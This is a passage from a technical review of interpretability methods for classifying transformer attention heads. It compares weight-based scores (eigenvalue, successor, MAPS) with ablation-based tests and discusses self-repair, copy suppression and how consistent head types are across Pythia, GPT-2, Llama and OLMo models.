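with a row for each possible current token and a column for each token that might precede the target. A large diagonal entry means that the head attends strongly when the two are the same. Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalue score of this matrix as well, and plotted each head by its two scores. In their two-layer model, all the induction heads were in the corner where both are high.

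"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" considers whether the matching test is circular. The heads were first noticed because they composed strongly with the previous-token head, meaning that the product of the relevant matrices was large relative to the matrices themselves, and the test examines the same product. The paper answers that a large product could just as well have had negative or mixed eigenvalues, and that nothing in the selection favored positive ones. This seems right, although it concerns only one small model.

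They later found a bug in the code that measured composition. The corrected figures still showed the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Because the test follows only one path, it can confirm that a head matches on the previous token but can't show what else the head matches on. Choosing a path is harder in larger models because there are more earlier heads to consider, and some information passes through feed-forward layers (MLPs), which are nonlinear and so can't be handled by simply multiplying matrices together.

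The eigenvalue score can also change when the head's behavior does not. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, and each has an attention score of 1 with itself and 0 with the other. Both eigenvalues are 1, so the eigenvalue score is 1. Subtracting 1 from all four entries leaves the attention pattern unchanged, because the softmax depends only on differences within a row, but the eigenvalues become 1 and −1 and the score drops to 0. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that attention scores for different query tokens are not comparable and that there is no clearly right way to normalize them. Subtracting each row's mean first would at least remove this ambiguity, since both versions of the example would then score 1. The full OV matrix has the same problem, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

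### What an eigenvalue profile can certify

Consider a head that turns each day of the week into the next one. On the seven days, its OV matrix has a single 1 in each row, in the column for the following day. Applying the matrix seven times brings every day back to itself, so each eigenvalue satisfies $\lambda^7 = 1$. The solutions are

$$\lambda_k = e^{2\pi i k/7}, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 6,$$

seven points spread evenly round the unit circle. They add up to 0 and their absolute values add up to 7, so the score is 0. One can get the same answer from the diagonal, since the sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, and no day raises its own logit.

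A perfect successor head for days therefore scores the same as a random matrix. The full set of eigenvalues, or eigenvalue profile, contains more information than the score, because a random matrix would hardly ever produce seven equal-sized eigenvalues at equal angles. But a head that maps each day to the previous one has the same seven eigenvalues, and so does a head that skips ahead three days. For a series that doesn't wrap around, the score is undefined. If a head maps A to B, B to C and so on, and Z to nothing, then applying its matrix 26 times gives zero, so every eigenvalue is 0 and the score is 0 divided by 0.

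High scores can also mislead. Here is an OV matrix for two tokens, with a column for each attended token (transposing a matrix doesn't change its eigenvalues):

| | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in token 1's logit | 1 | 10 |
| Change in token 2's logit | 0 | 1 |

Both eigenvalues are 1, so the score is 1, the highest possible. But when the head attends to token 2, it promotes token 1 ten times as much as token 2, which the eigenvalues don't reflect. Most people would describe this head as mapping token 2 to token 1.

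Elhage and colleagues point out that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. For example, the matrix with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it also scores 1, but attending to token 2 raises token 1's logit by 3 and lowers token 2's own logit by 1. This can happen because the eigenvectors are not at right angles to each other.

A high score guarantees that the diagonal entries have a positive sum, so the head copies on average over the vocabulary. Elhage and colleagues treat it as strong evidence of copying but not as proof. They also tried other definitions, such as how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's, and these gave consistent results for their heads. The score is also limited for comparing two models because it doesn't depend on which tokens a head copies. A head that copies only names and one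 that copies only numbers can both score 1. A score near 0 rules out general copying but doesn't show what the head does instead.

### Name movers and successor heads

To find a more specific type, researchers can read the output tokens directly. They choose some input tokens, multiply their embeddings by the head's OV product and then the unembedding, and check whether the expected token ranks near the top. Unlike an eigenvalue test, this works for any function expressible as a list of token pairs.

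Wang and colleagues, who worked out GPT-2 small's circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, used such a check for name-mover heads. Their copy score is the share of names for which the name's own logit is among the five highest. For heads that suppress names, they flipped the sign of the output and applied the same test. The score shows what a head would write if it attended to a name but doesn't show whether the head attends to names, so Wang and colleagues needed other evidence for the head's part in the circuit.

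Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, built a similar test for heads that increment. Their dataset has eight series:

- the numbers 1 to 200
- number words from "one" to "twenty"
- "first" to "tenth"
- days of the week
- short forms of the days
- months
- short forms of the months
- letters

"Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads in the Wild" passes each token through the embedding and the model's first MLP, then through the head's OV product and the unembedding. For example, the head succeeds on "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day. The successor score is the share of tokens on which the head succeeds, and a head counts as a successor head if its score is above one half.

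This test is looser than the name-mover score in one respect, because the successor only has to beat the other members of its series. A head could score "Tuesday" below an unrelated word and still pass. The result also depends on the mix of tokens in the dataset, where 200 of the 294 tokens, counting each once, are plain numbers. A head that incremented only numbers could pass, while a head that handled every day, month, letter and word but no plain numbers would score about 0.32 and fail. Including variants of the tokens with and without a leading space shifts these proportions somewhat. Gould and colleagues also report separate scores for each series in three models, which are a better basis for saying that two heads have the same function.

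They found successor heads in models from three families, Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2, with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. They call this evidence for a weak form of universality. GPT-2 Large is in this size range, but none of its heads pass. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head (layer 12, head 0) scores eight times as high as the next best, so a wide range of cut-offs would identify it as the model's only successor head.

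Gould and colleagues also scored heads on Roman numerals, which they had left out of the dataset. Many of the successor heads scored well, including those in every Pythia model they tested, but scores were low in the original Llama-7B. Two heads can therefore pass the main test but differ on a series it doesn't include.

Including the first MLP means that the MLP could be doing the incrementing while the head only passes the result along. To check this, Gould and colleagues decoded the MLP's output without the successor head in two models. They got the successor less than 1% of the time, and more often got the usual next word, such as "morning" after "Sunday", so the head is essential to the incrementing.

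Some evidence also suggests that the heads use similar inputs. In Pythia-1.4B, a sparse autoencoder trained on the first MLP's output has features that correspond to the last digit of a number. One feature is active for 2, 32, "second", "twelve" and "February". The same structure appeared in Pythia-2.8B and in a retrained GPT-2 medium. However, attempts to use these features to change how the Pythia-1.4B head increments days or letters failed, even though both are in the dataset. The head may increment them using other information, in which case a single successor score combines at least two mechanisms.

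### The other jobs of a successor head

Because the successor score tests only one function, Gould and colleagues looked at what the best head in Pythia-1.4B does on ordinary text. In 128 passages from the Pile, a large collection of training text, they found the places where the head's direct contribution improved the model's prediction. They sorted these into four behaviors, using rules about which tokens the head attended to and what came next.

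- In succession, the next token is the successor of a token the head attends to, as when "third" follows a mention of the second round.
- In acronym completion, the head attends to a word and promotes an acronym that ends in its initial. After "Microsoft Test Manager (", for example, the next token is "MT".
- In copying, the next token has already appeared and the head attends to it.
- In greater-than behavior, the next token comes later in a series than an attended token but is not its immediate successor, such as "third" after "first".

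Succession accounted for 38% of the total improvement. When the researchers replaced the head's output with its output on random text instead of its average output, the shares were 33% for succession, 11% each for acronyms and copying, and 10% for greater-than. About a third of the improvement fitted none of the four. The rules are fairly loose because most accept any of the five most-attended tokens, so some of these cases may be coincidences.

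The head's weights partly show the greater-than behavior. For an input such as "third", the OV matrix gives higher logits to later members of the series than to earlier ones. The successor score misses this because it depends only on which member has the highest logit. It also wouldn't detect the head's role in completing acronyms. Gould and colleagues studied only this head on natural text, so it is unknown whether successor heads in other models also complete acronyms. If they don't, "successor head" would still be a fair name for the function they share, but it would be a poor basis for predicting the effect of removing one.

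### MAPS

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extend this kind of test to many functions at once. Their method, MAPS, takes a list $D_R$ of token pairs for a relation $R$, such as countries and their capitals, and computes the share of pairs for which the second token is among the $k$ highest entries in the first token's row of $M$:

$$\phi_R(M) = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[\,t \in \operatorname{top}_k(M_s)\,\right]$$

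Here $M_s$ is the row for token $s$, and the indicator is 1 when $t$ is among the top $k$ and 0 otherwise. A head implements the relation if the score reaches 15%, which for 32 country-capital pairs means at least five correct. Replacing $M_s$ with $-M_s$ tests whether the head suppresses the relation.

The 15% cut-off is lower than Gould's 50%, but here the right token has to come near the top of the whole vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva checked the cut-off against random matrices with the same mean and spread as each layer's real OV products. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In the sixth, GPT-2 xl, 5 random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads. A head is therefore very unlikely to pass by chance, but it can pass by getting only 5 of 32 capitals right, which is too few to call it a specialist in capitals.

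In GPT-2 small, MAPS found all three name movers and both name-suppressing heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. It also found 21 other name-copying heads, which makes 24 name copiers among the model's 144 heads. Wang and colleagues had already identified six of the 21 as backups, which take over when the main heads are missing. The main text of the MAPS paper reports 25 newly found heads with "similar operations", which may include some that suppress names. In GPT-2 medium, MAPS found 31 name-copying heads and 15 country-to-capital heads beyond those in earlier work.

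Whether the extra heads are name movers depends on the definition. They copy a name when they attend to it. For the heads that Wang and colleagues had not classified, the scores from the weights correlated at 0.94 with what the heads wrote when forced to attend to the name. But a name mover in the original sense must also pick out the right name in a particular kind of sentence. Elhelo and Geva suggest that the extra heads may take part in other, similar tasks.

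They report that the highest score for a given relation is often similar across models, and they take this as support for universality. The table shows how many heads pass for each of five relations in three of the models, with the best head's score in brackets.

| Relation | GPT-2 xl | Pythia 6.9B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name copying | 71 (0.92) | 27 (0.96) | 14 (0.83) |
| Country to capital | 60 (0.98) | 26 (0.97) | 26 (0.87) |
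| Copying any word | 35 (0.52) | 11 (0.53) | 1 (0.22) |
| Verb to past tense | 15 (0.28) | 17 (0.81) | 18 (0.81) |
| Word to first letter | 4 (0.32) | 13 (0.67) | 19 (0.95) |

The best scores are close for names and capitals but not for past tenses and first letters, and a cut-off of 50% would leave GPT-2 xl with no heads for either of the last two. Any claim of universality based on MAPS therefore has to be made for a specific relation. The counts vary even more than the best scores. GPT-2 xl has five times as many name-copying heads as Llama-3.1 70B, even though Llama has more than four times as many heads in total.

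Elhelo and Geva also found that heads' scores for a relation spread continuously from low to high, with no distinct group of strong heads. In Pythia-1.4B, by contrast, a single successor head was an outlier. In Pythia 6.9B, 14 heads pass for the relation between a year and the following year, also a kind of incrementing, and the best of them scores 0.99. The two tests differ in several ways and were run on different models, so the results don't conflict, but they suggest that far fewer incrementing heads would pass a strict test than a lenient one.

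Many heads meet the criterion for more than one relation. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the classified heads implement relations from at least two of the four broad categories (algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation), compared with 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama-3.1 models. Elhelo and Geva suggest that each head has more functions in smaller models. A name-copying head is then more likely to have other functions in GPT-2 xl than in Llama-3.1, even if the two heads have equal name-copying scores.

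MAPS can only find relations that are on its list. To look for others, Elhelo and Geva took the 30 tokens that each head's OV product amplifies most, collected the five strongest outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described a pattern in 62% of the heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. For example, one head in Pythia 6.9B turns weeks into months and months into years. In a sample checked by human raters, they agreed with GPT-4o 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o described a pattern that the raters couldn't see. This method helps to find unexpected functions, but using it to compare models would also require a rule for deciding when two descriptions mean the same thing.

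### Comparing weight-based scores across models

A model's vocabulary affects all of these tests. MAPS uses only pairs in which both words are single tokens, so its list of countries and capitals has 45 pairs for Llama-3.1, 43 for GPT-2 and 32 for Pythia. Some relations drop out entirely for some models. The value of $k$ also has to change, because Llama-3.1 has about 130,000 tokens, against about 50,000 for the others, and often has more ways to write the same word. For most relations, Elhelo and Geva use $k = 25$ in Llama-3.1 and $k = 10$ in the other models, which is almost the same fraction of each vocabulary. For copying, they use $k = 3$ in Llama-3.1 and $k = 1$ in the others.

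Even so, spelling variants may explain part of the low copying count for Llama. Llama-3.1 has tokens for "Hello" with and without a capital or a leading space, along with "Hallo", "Bonjour" and "Hola". If a head promotes several variants slightly more than the exact token it attended to, it fails a top-3 test even though it copies the word. A fairer comparison might count any variant as correct, as Elhage and colleagues suggest when they mention accepting the $k$ most increased tokens.

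Results also depend on whether one takes token embeddings before or after the first MLP. Gould and colleagues include the MLP for every model. Elhelo and Geva include it for all their models except Llama-3.1 70B, where they got better results without it. Choosing the version that works best in each model is reasonable if the aim is to find as many functions as possible, but it is riskier as a test of universality because it makes a type more likely to turn up in every model. The choice doesn't apply to heads in the first layer, which come before the first MLP or run in parallel with it.

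Normalization matters more for eigenvalues than for rankings. Before each layer, the model rescales the residual-stream vector at each position by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Elhage and colleagues fold the fixed parts of this step into the neighboring weights, but the factor varies with the input. It multiplies a whole row of the OV matrix by a positive number, which keeps the tokens within the row in the same order, so top-$k$ scores and successor scores are unaffected. Eigenvalues can change because they depend on how the rows compare with each other.

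Position encoding mainly complicates the matching test. Rotary encoding doesn't change the OV matrix, but it makes the QK product vary with distance, so there is no single attention matrix to test. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by using models that add position information just before computing queries and keys, which keeps the content part of the matrix separate. In models such as GPT-2, which add position information to the residual stream, an induction head that uses pointer arithmetic would behave like other induction heads on repeated text but fail the matching test.

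Grouped attention makes head counts harder to interpret because the heads in a group share $W_V$, so their OV products differ only in $W_O$. Elhelo and Geva found that grouped heads in Llama-3.1 often implement the same relation, or one promotes what another suppresses. Four name-copying heads in a single group are therefore weaker evidence of a repeated function than four in separate layers of GPT-2. Groups would be a more natural unit for comparing models with and without grouped attention, at least for what heads read.

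### What a head would write and what it does write

All OV scores assume that the head puts its full attention on the token in question. Elhelo and Geva tested how much this matters by running the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checking which tokens each head promoted at the last word. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the scores from the weights and the observed outputs was between 0.7 and 0.95 for most relations. In Pythia 6.9B, the correlation for copying was 0.88 when they made each head attend only to the word itself, but 0.45 when the head attended normally. For name copying, it fell from 0.94 to 0.62.

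Head 8.11 in GPT-2 small has a name-copying score of 0.88, computed from its weights, but how often it promoted the name depended on the prompt. It did so only 23% of the time on the prompt about a document, with names in place of England, and 92% of the time on a prompt that gave two examples of repeating a name before presenting a third. The difference came from the head's attention, since its weights were the same for both prompts.

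MAPS also leaves out the constant bias terms in a head's value and output steps, and it cannot express functions that depend on position or on phrases of several words. It classifies few heads in the early layers, perhaps because these heads write information for later layers rather than for the output. A previous-token head, for example, has no characteristic OV matrix of this kind.

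## Criteria based on what breaks when a head is removed

Researchers can also classify heads by what goes wrong when they remove them, which does not require a characteristic OV matrix. An ablation signature is the profile of losses across tasks that follows from removing a head or a group of heads $h$:

$$s(h) = \big(\Delta_1(h), \dots, \Delta_T(h)\big), \qquad \Delta_t(h) = m_t(\text{full model}) - m_t(\text{model without } h)$$

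Here $m_t$ measures performance on task $t$, for example accuracy. The signature has one large entry if the model uses the head only for copying, and all its entries are large if every task depends on the head. If heads in two models have similar signatures, the models use them in similar ways, even if the heads attend to different places.

Researchers often measure only one or two entries of this profile. The size of each entry depends on what they replace the head with, how they measure performance and how the rest of the model reacts.

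### What takes the head's place

The simplest method is zero ablation, which sets a head's output to zero. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces it to Michel and colleagues (2019), who tested the 144 heads of the language model BERT and found that most contributed little.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero ablation gave noisy results. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct token's logit on half the prompts and 1 on the others. Zero ablation removes these contributions, lowering the logit by 2 on average. Mean ablation replaces both values with 2, so the average stays the same and only the difference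 between prompts disappears.

The reference texts therefore determine what mean ablation removes. Wang and colleagues studied the indirect object task, in which a model reads a sentence like the one about Mary and John and must name the recipient ("Mary"), not the repeated subject ("John"). Every sentence in the task repeats a name, and averaging over these sentences would preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

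A third method, resample ablation, replaces the head's output with its output on an unrelated text. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) compared several methods in language and vision models. Resampling usually did the most damage, but each method did the least damage in some settings. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, reports that the practical versions of mean ablation often barely separated one group of heads from another, and uses zero ablation instead. Losses in two models are therefore comparable only if the researcher used the same ablation method in both.

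All these methods let later layers respond to the change, so they measure a head's total effect. Direct-effect ablation removes only the head's direct contribution to the final logits and leaves the input to every later component unchanged.

### Removing the right thing and measuring the loss

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes a programming error that makes an ablation meaningless. In GPT-2 small, each attention layer joins its 12 heads' outputs end to end, 64 numbers per head, and multiplies the result by $W_O$. Setting a head's 64 numbers to zero removes that head only if it is done before the multiplication, because afterwards each number combines the outputs of all 12 heads. Huang found existing code that set 64 numbers to zero after the multiplication. On a simple copying task, the correct and incorrect methods gave almost uncorrelated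 scores for the 144 heads (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads shared no heads.

Accuracy can also miss the damage from removing a head. GPT-2 small scored 0% on Huang's arithmetic task, so no ablation could lower its score. It scored 99.5% on the copying task, where removing a head can make the model much less confident without changing its top answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which changes in both cases.

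Even a correct ablation needs a comparison, because removing any heads may do some harm. The matched-random control removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. Huang chose the five most important heads using half of the copying examples and tested them on the other half. Removing them one at a time lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which cuts its probability by about a third. Removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.051 on average, and none of 1,000 random sets had as large an effect as the chosen five.

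Huang then tested whether the five heads matter more for copying than for arithmetic. They mattered more for copying by 0.139, but about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large, and in a larger rerun 27% did. The heads clearly matter for copying, but perhaps only because they matter for most tasks.

Four of the five chosen heads are in the first two layers. The copying task is a minimal version of induction, yet GPT-2 small's well-known induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are not on the list. Huang doesn't claim that the chosen heads perform induction. If removing a head hurts performance on a single task, the task depends on that head. But removing a head that prepares input for the rest of the model can hurt performance more than removing one that performs the operation the task is meant to test.

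### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads in GPT-2 small that together do most of the indirect object task. When they removed all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference (the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John") fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail.

Other heads had taken over, so an ablation signature would give the name movers an entry close to zero on the task that defines them. The researchers picked the eight heads with the largest direct effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of these closely resembled name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied them, one mostly copied the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

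Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that this compensation, called self-repair, also occurs on ordinary text and in several model families. They define it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit directly, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. In the models studied, self-repair was partial on average for many heads in later layers. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

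Self-repair does not even require another head. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual-stream vector by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

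for a head with no other components after it. Suppose the correct logit is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and $S/S' = 1.02$. The change is then $0.24 - 0.51 = -0.27$, so a 2% change in scale hides almost half of the head's effect. They estimate that normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair. Zero ablation can change the scale especially strongly, and for one head in Pythia-160M it could raise the correct logit even where the head had been helping.

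Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout.

Backup heads are a serious problem for comparing models. If two models have the same kind of name mover but only one has backups, removing the name mover will have different effects in the two models. A researcher can reduce the problem by removing the backups too, or by measuring direct effects, but a direct effect misses what a head does through later heads.

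### A test that keeps only the proposed function

Two heads in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues called negative name movers, suppress names and so make the right answer less likely on the indirect object task. If this task were the only measure, removing them would improve the model.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary text and found it useful. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely. The head does the same with names, but on the indirect object task the name it suppresses is the right answer.

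The head's weights fit this account. For 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. McDougall and colleagues also tested attention by using the direction that predicts a token as the query and scoring it against the keys of all tokens. The same token's key scored highest in 96% of cases.

They then used an unusual ablation that removes everything except the proposed function. It has three steps:

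1. Split the head's output into separate contributions from each earlier token.
2. Keep the contributions from the 5% of those tokens that the model is predicting most strongly at that point, and replace the others with averages.
3. From each contribution that remains, keep only the part that lowers that token's own logit.

If copy suppression were all that the head did, the model's output would stay the same. McDougall and colleagues measured the change with the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. They compared the result with mean ablation of the head's direct effect:

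$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{function kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean ablation}}}$$

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only which tokens contribute gave 95.2%, and restricting only what the head writes gave 81.1%, so most of what the description misses is in the head's output. However, the attention restriction is fairly lenient because the model still sets the attention weights for the remaining tokens. A stricter version based on the query vectors explained less. McDougall and colleagues also say they cannot predict exactly when, or how strongly, the head will suppress a token.

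An ordinary ablation shows that a head matters but not why. A head scores low on this test if it matters for some other reason, so the test gives better evidence that heads in two models have the same function. A researcher could apply the same three steps to candidate heads in both models and compare the share of each head's effect that is explained. McDougall and colleagues did only part of this. They repeated the attention test in GPT-2 medium, where the two heads with the clearest results were among the three that contributed most against the right answer on the indirect object task. They also found weaker copy suppression in Pythia.

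Copy suppression also explains some self-repair. If the name movers no longer promote "Mary", the suppressing heads have less to suppress, so their harmful effect shrinks. When McDougall and colleagues removed name movers from GPT-2 small, this accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

### Component types across the Pythia models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the same head types in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. At each point, they used an automatic method to find a small circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance on a task. They scored every head in the circuit for induction, successor, copy-suppression and name-mover behavior, using published tests such as the name-mover copy score and, for copy suppression, the share explained by the three-step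 ablation.

Adding up the scores for each type and normalising the sum over training gave curves that mainly show when a function appears in a circuit. They don't show how many heads perform it, because one head with a score of 0.9 adds as much as three with 0.3. In most models, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion, as the model learned the indirect object task or just before.

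Individual heads were much less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, 5.9, lost its function late in training, just as head 11.0 gained it.

To check whether the circuit kept working in the same way, Tigges and colleagues measured three shares by path patching, which changes a head's influence on chosen later components and leaves its other influences alone. These are the shares of

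- the heads' direct effect on the logits that comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads
- the effect on the name movers that comes from S-inhibition heads
- the effect on the S-inhibition heads that comes from induction and duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token.

In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the share for the logits was above 70%, and the other two were generally above 50%. All three were stable once the circuit had formed. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the component types and the algorithm tend to replicate across model sizes, with small differences. For example, Pythia-160M, unlike other models, used no duplicate-token heads.

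Copy-suppression heads hurt GPT-2 small on this task because they lower the logit of the recipient. In Pythia, both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads help by lowering the logit of the name that has occurred more often, which is the subject. Heads with the same function therefore have ablation effects of opposite sign on the same task. The shares don't show this because they add up absolute effects, so a head that helps by 1 counts the same as a head that hurts by 1.

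Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their models all come from one family, with the same architecture and training data. More complex tasks might also allow more varied algorithms.

### The same task in three model families

In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a preprint from June, Xu (2026) compared models from different families. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its feed-forward layers has 64 experts and uses 8 of them for each token, so the model uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters at a time.

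Xu chose heads by their attention patterns, using fixed selectivity cut-offs or the five highest scores. For the indirect object task, Xu counted a head as a name mover if it attended from the last position much more to the recipient than to the subject, and as an S-inhibition head if it did the reverse. Xu removed each group by mean ablation and measured top-1 accuracy, the share of 500 prompts on which the correct name had the highest logit of all tokens. The table gives the change in percentage points.

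| Heads removed | Pythia 1B (90% before) | OLMo 1B (88%) | OLMoE 1B-7B (59%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

In each model, removing a different group of heads does the most damage. In Pythia, removing the name-mover heads even improves performance. Xu calls these heads correlates, since they attend to the right name only because earlier layers have already computed the answer.

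Another of Xu's results makes this doubtful. Removing the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together reduced Pythia's performance by 53 points, whereas their separate effects add up to only 26. The model then slightly preferred the subject. The name-mover heads evidently matter once the S-inhibition heads are gone, as one would expect if the two groups compensate for each other.

Accuracy is also a poor guide to OLMoE. The intact model ranked the recipient above the subject on 99.6% of prompts, and its accuracy was low only because other words often outranked both names. A gain of 26 points must therefore come almost entirely from the recipient outranking those other words more often, not the subject. Removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the average logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, so by logit difference, S-inhibition is important in OLMoE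 too.

### Four tasks and five outcomes

Xu repeated the procedure on three more tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the successor task, it continues a series of five items, such as days or numbers. In the variable binding task, it reads where two people live and must then name one person's city. For each task, Xu picked heads that attend to the token that seems most relevant, and also tested the general groups. The table shows which group mattered most and the change in accuracy.

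| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | previous-token (−82) | S-inhibition (−32) | name-mover (−18) |
| Greater-than | heads attending to the start year (−69) | no effect on accuracy, smaller logit margin | previous-token (−6) |
| Successor | heads attending to the current item (−38), previous-token (−28) | heads attending to the current item (−81) | previous-token (−58) |
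| Variable binding | task heads interfere (+37) | previous-token (−32) | previous-token (−38) |

This grid is the closest thing here to a set of ablation signatures. Removing Pythia's previous-token heads lowers its score by 82 points on the indirect object task, 28 on successor sequences and 6 on variable binding, and does not change its greater-than score. Removing OLMoE's raises its score by 26 points on the indirect object task but lowers it by 58 on successor sequences, 38 on variable binding and 6 on greater-than. The heads have the same attention pattern in both models but very different uses. Pythia's unchanged greater-than score also suggests that its 82-point loss on the indirect object task is not just general damage.

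Xu concludes that no two of the 12 cells share the same main group at a comparable effect size. That seems too strong, because removing previous-token heads lowers variable-binding accuracy by 32 points from 79 in OLMo and by 38 points from 91 in OLMoE, which is about 41% of the original accuracy in both. Xu also proposes that mixture-of-experts models rely on previous-token heads for such tasks. The evidence for this comes from one model, and on the greater-than task, removing those heads lowers accuracy only slightly more than removing the task-specific heads (6.0 points against 4.6).

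The divergence may be limited to tasks that combine several steps. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), used the same procedure on simpler functions and found that a group of three to six induction heads was necessary in every model it tested.

Xu defines five outcomes based on the change in performance and the ratio of that change to the change from removing random heads in the same layers.

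| Outcome | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Primary cause | the largest effect of any group for that model and task, at least 3 times the random control |
| Secondary cause | typically at least 10 points and 3 times the control, but another group has a larger effect |
| Correlate | little or no effect, although the heads have the expected attention pattern |
| Interferer | removal improves performance, both for the group and for its heads individually |
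| Null | within about one standard deviation of the control, or at most twice its size |

The categories overlap, since a group with the expected pattern but no effect can be either a correlate or a null. Xu also doesn't always follow the thresholds, listing OLMo's name movers as a partial secondary cause even though their ratio is only 1.8.

Xu is confident of only one case of interference, the variable-binding heads in Pythia. Removing five of them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token, and Xu thinks that what they write when they do so competes with the real computation. After Xu excluded heads of this kind and took the next best, removing the new group lowered accuracy by 16 points. The same exclusion failed in OLMo, where the heads that attend mainly to the first token included some that the task needs. Xu therefore recommends removing heads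 one at a time, but the effects of single removals don't add up to the effect of removing the group. Removing each of Pythia's five heads alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points, for a total of at least 65, while removing all five together raised it by only 37.

### How controls change the verdicts

Xu first compared each group with a single random draw of heads and later repeated some of the comparisons with ten draws. The table shows how the results changed. The last column is the distance between the group's effect and the average of the ten draws, in standard deviations of the draws.

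| Heads removed | Effect | One draw | Ten draws (mean ± s.d.) | Ratio, one draw → ten | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, S-inhibition | −32 | +5 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | "infinite" → 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Pythia, S-inhibition | −33 | −6 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | 5 → 7.4 | 3.9 |
| OLMoE, name-mover | −18 | −0.6 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | 30 → 34 | 3.4 |
| Pythia, successor | −38 | −3.4 | −21.0 ± 29.5 | 11 → 1.8 | 0.6 |
| OLMo, successor | −81 | −41 | −57.5 ± 18.1 | 2 → 1.4 | 1.3 |

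OLMo's S-inhibition heads had an "infinite" ratio because the one random draw happened to improve accuracy. With ten draws, the ratio is 4.8. This still passes the threshold for a primary cause, but the heads are no longer the clearest case in the study. Xu's list of outcomes still gives the ratio as infinite.

The successor result in Pythia changes more. With one random draw of heads as the control, the loss from removing the chosen heads looked 11 times as large as the control's. With ten draws, the ratio is 1.8, which is a null result by Xu's criterion. The random draws ranged from a loss of 73 points to a gain of 1, possibly because some included heads that the task needs, such as previous-token heads. It is also doubtful that the chosen heads are successor heads, because the top one puts 91% of its attention on the previous item and 7% on the current one. Xu infers that Pythia continues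 a series by a different mechanism, but did not test what the heads write. Gould and colleagues did, and found successor heads in Pythia models of many sizes.

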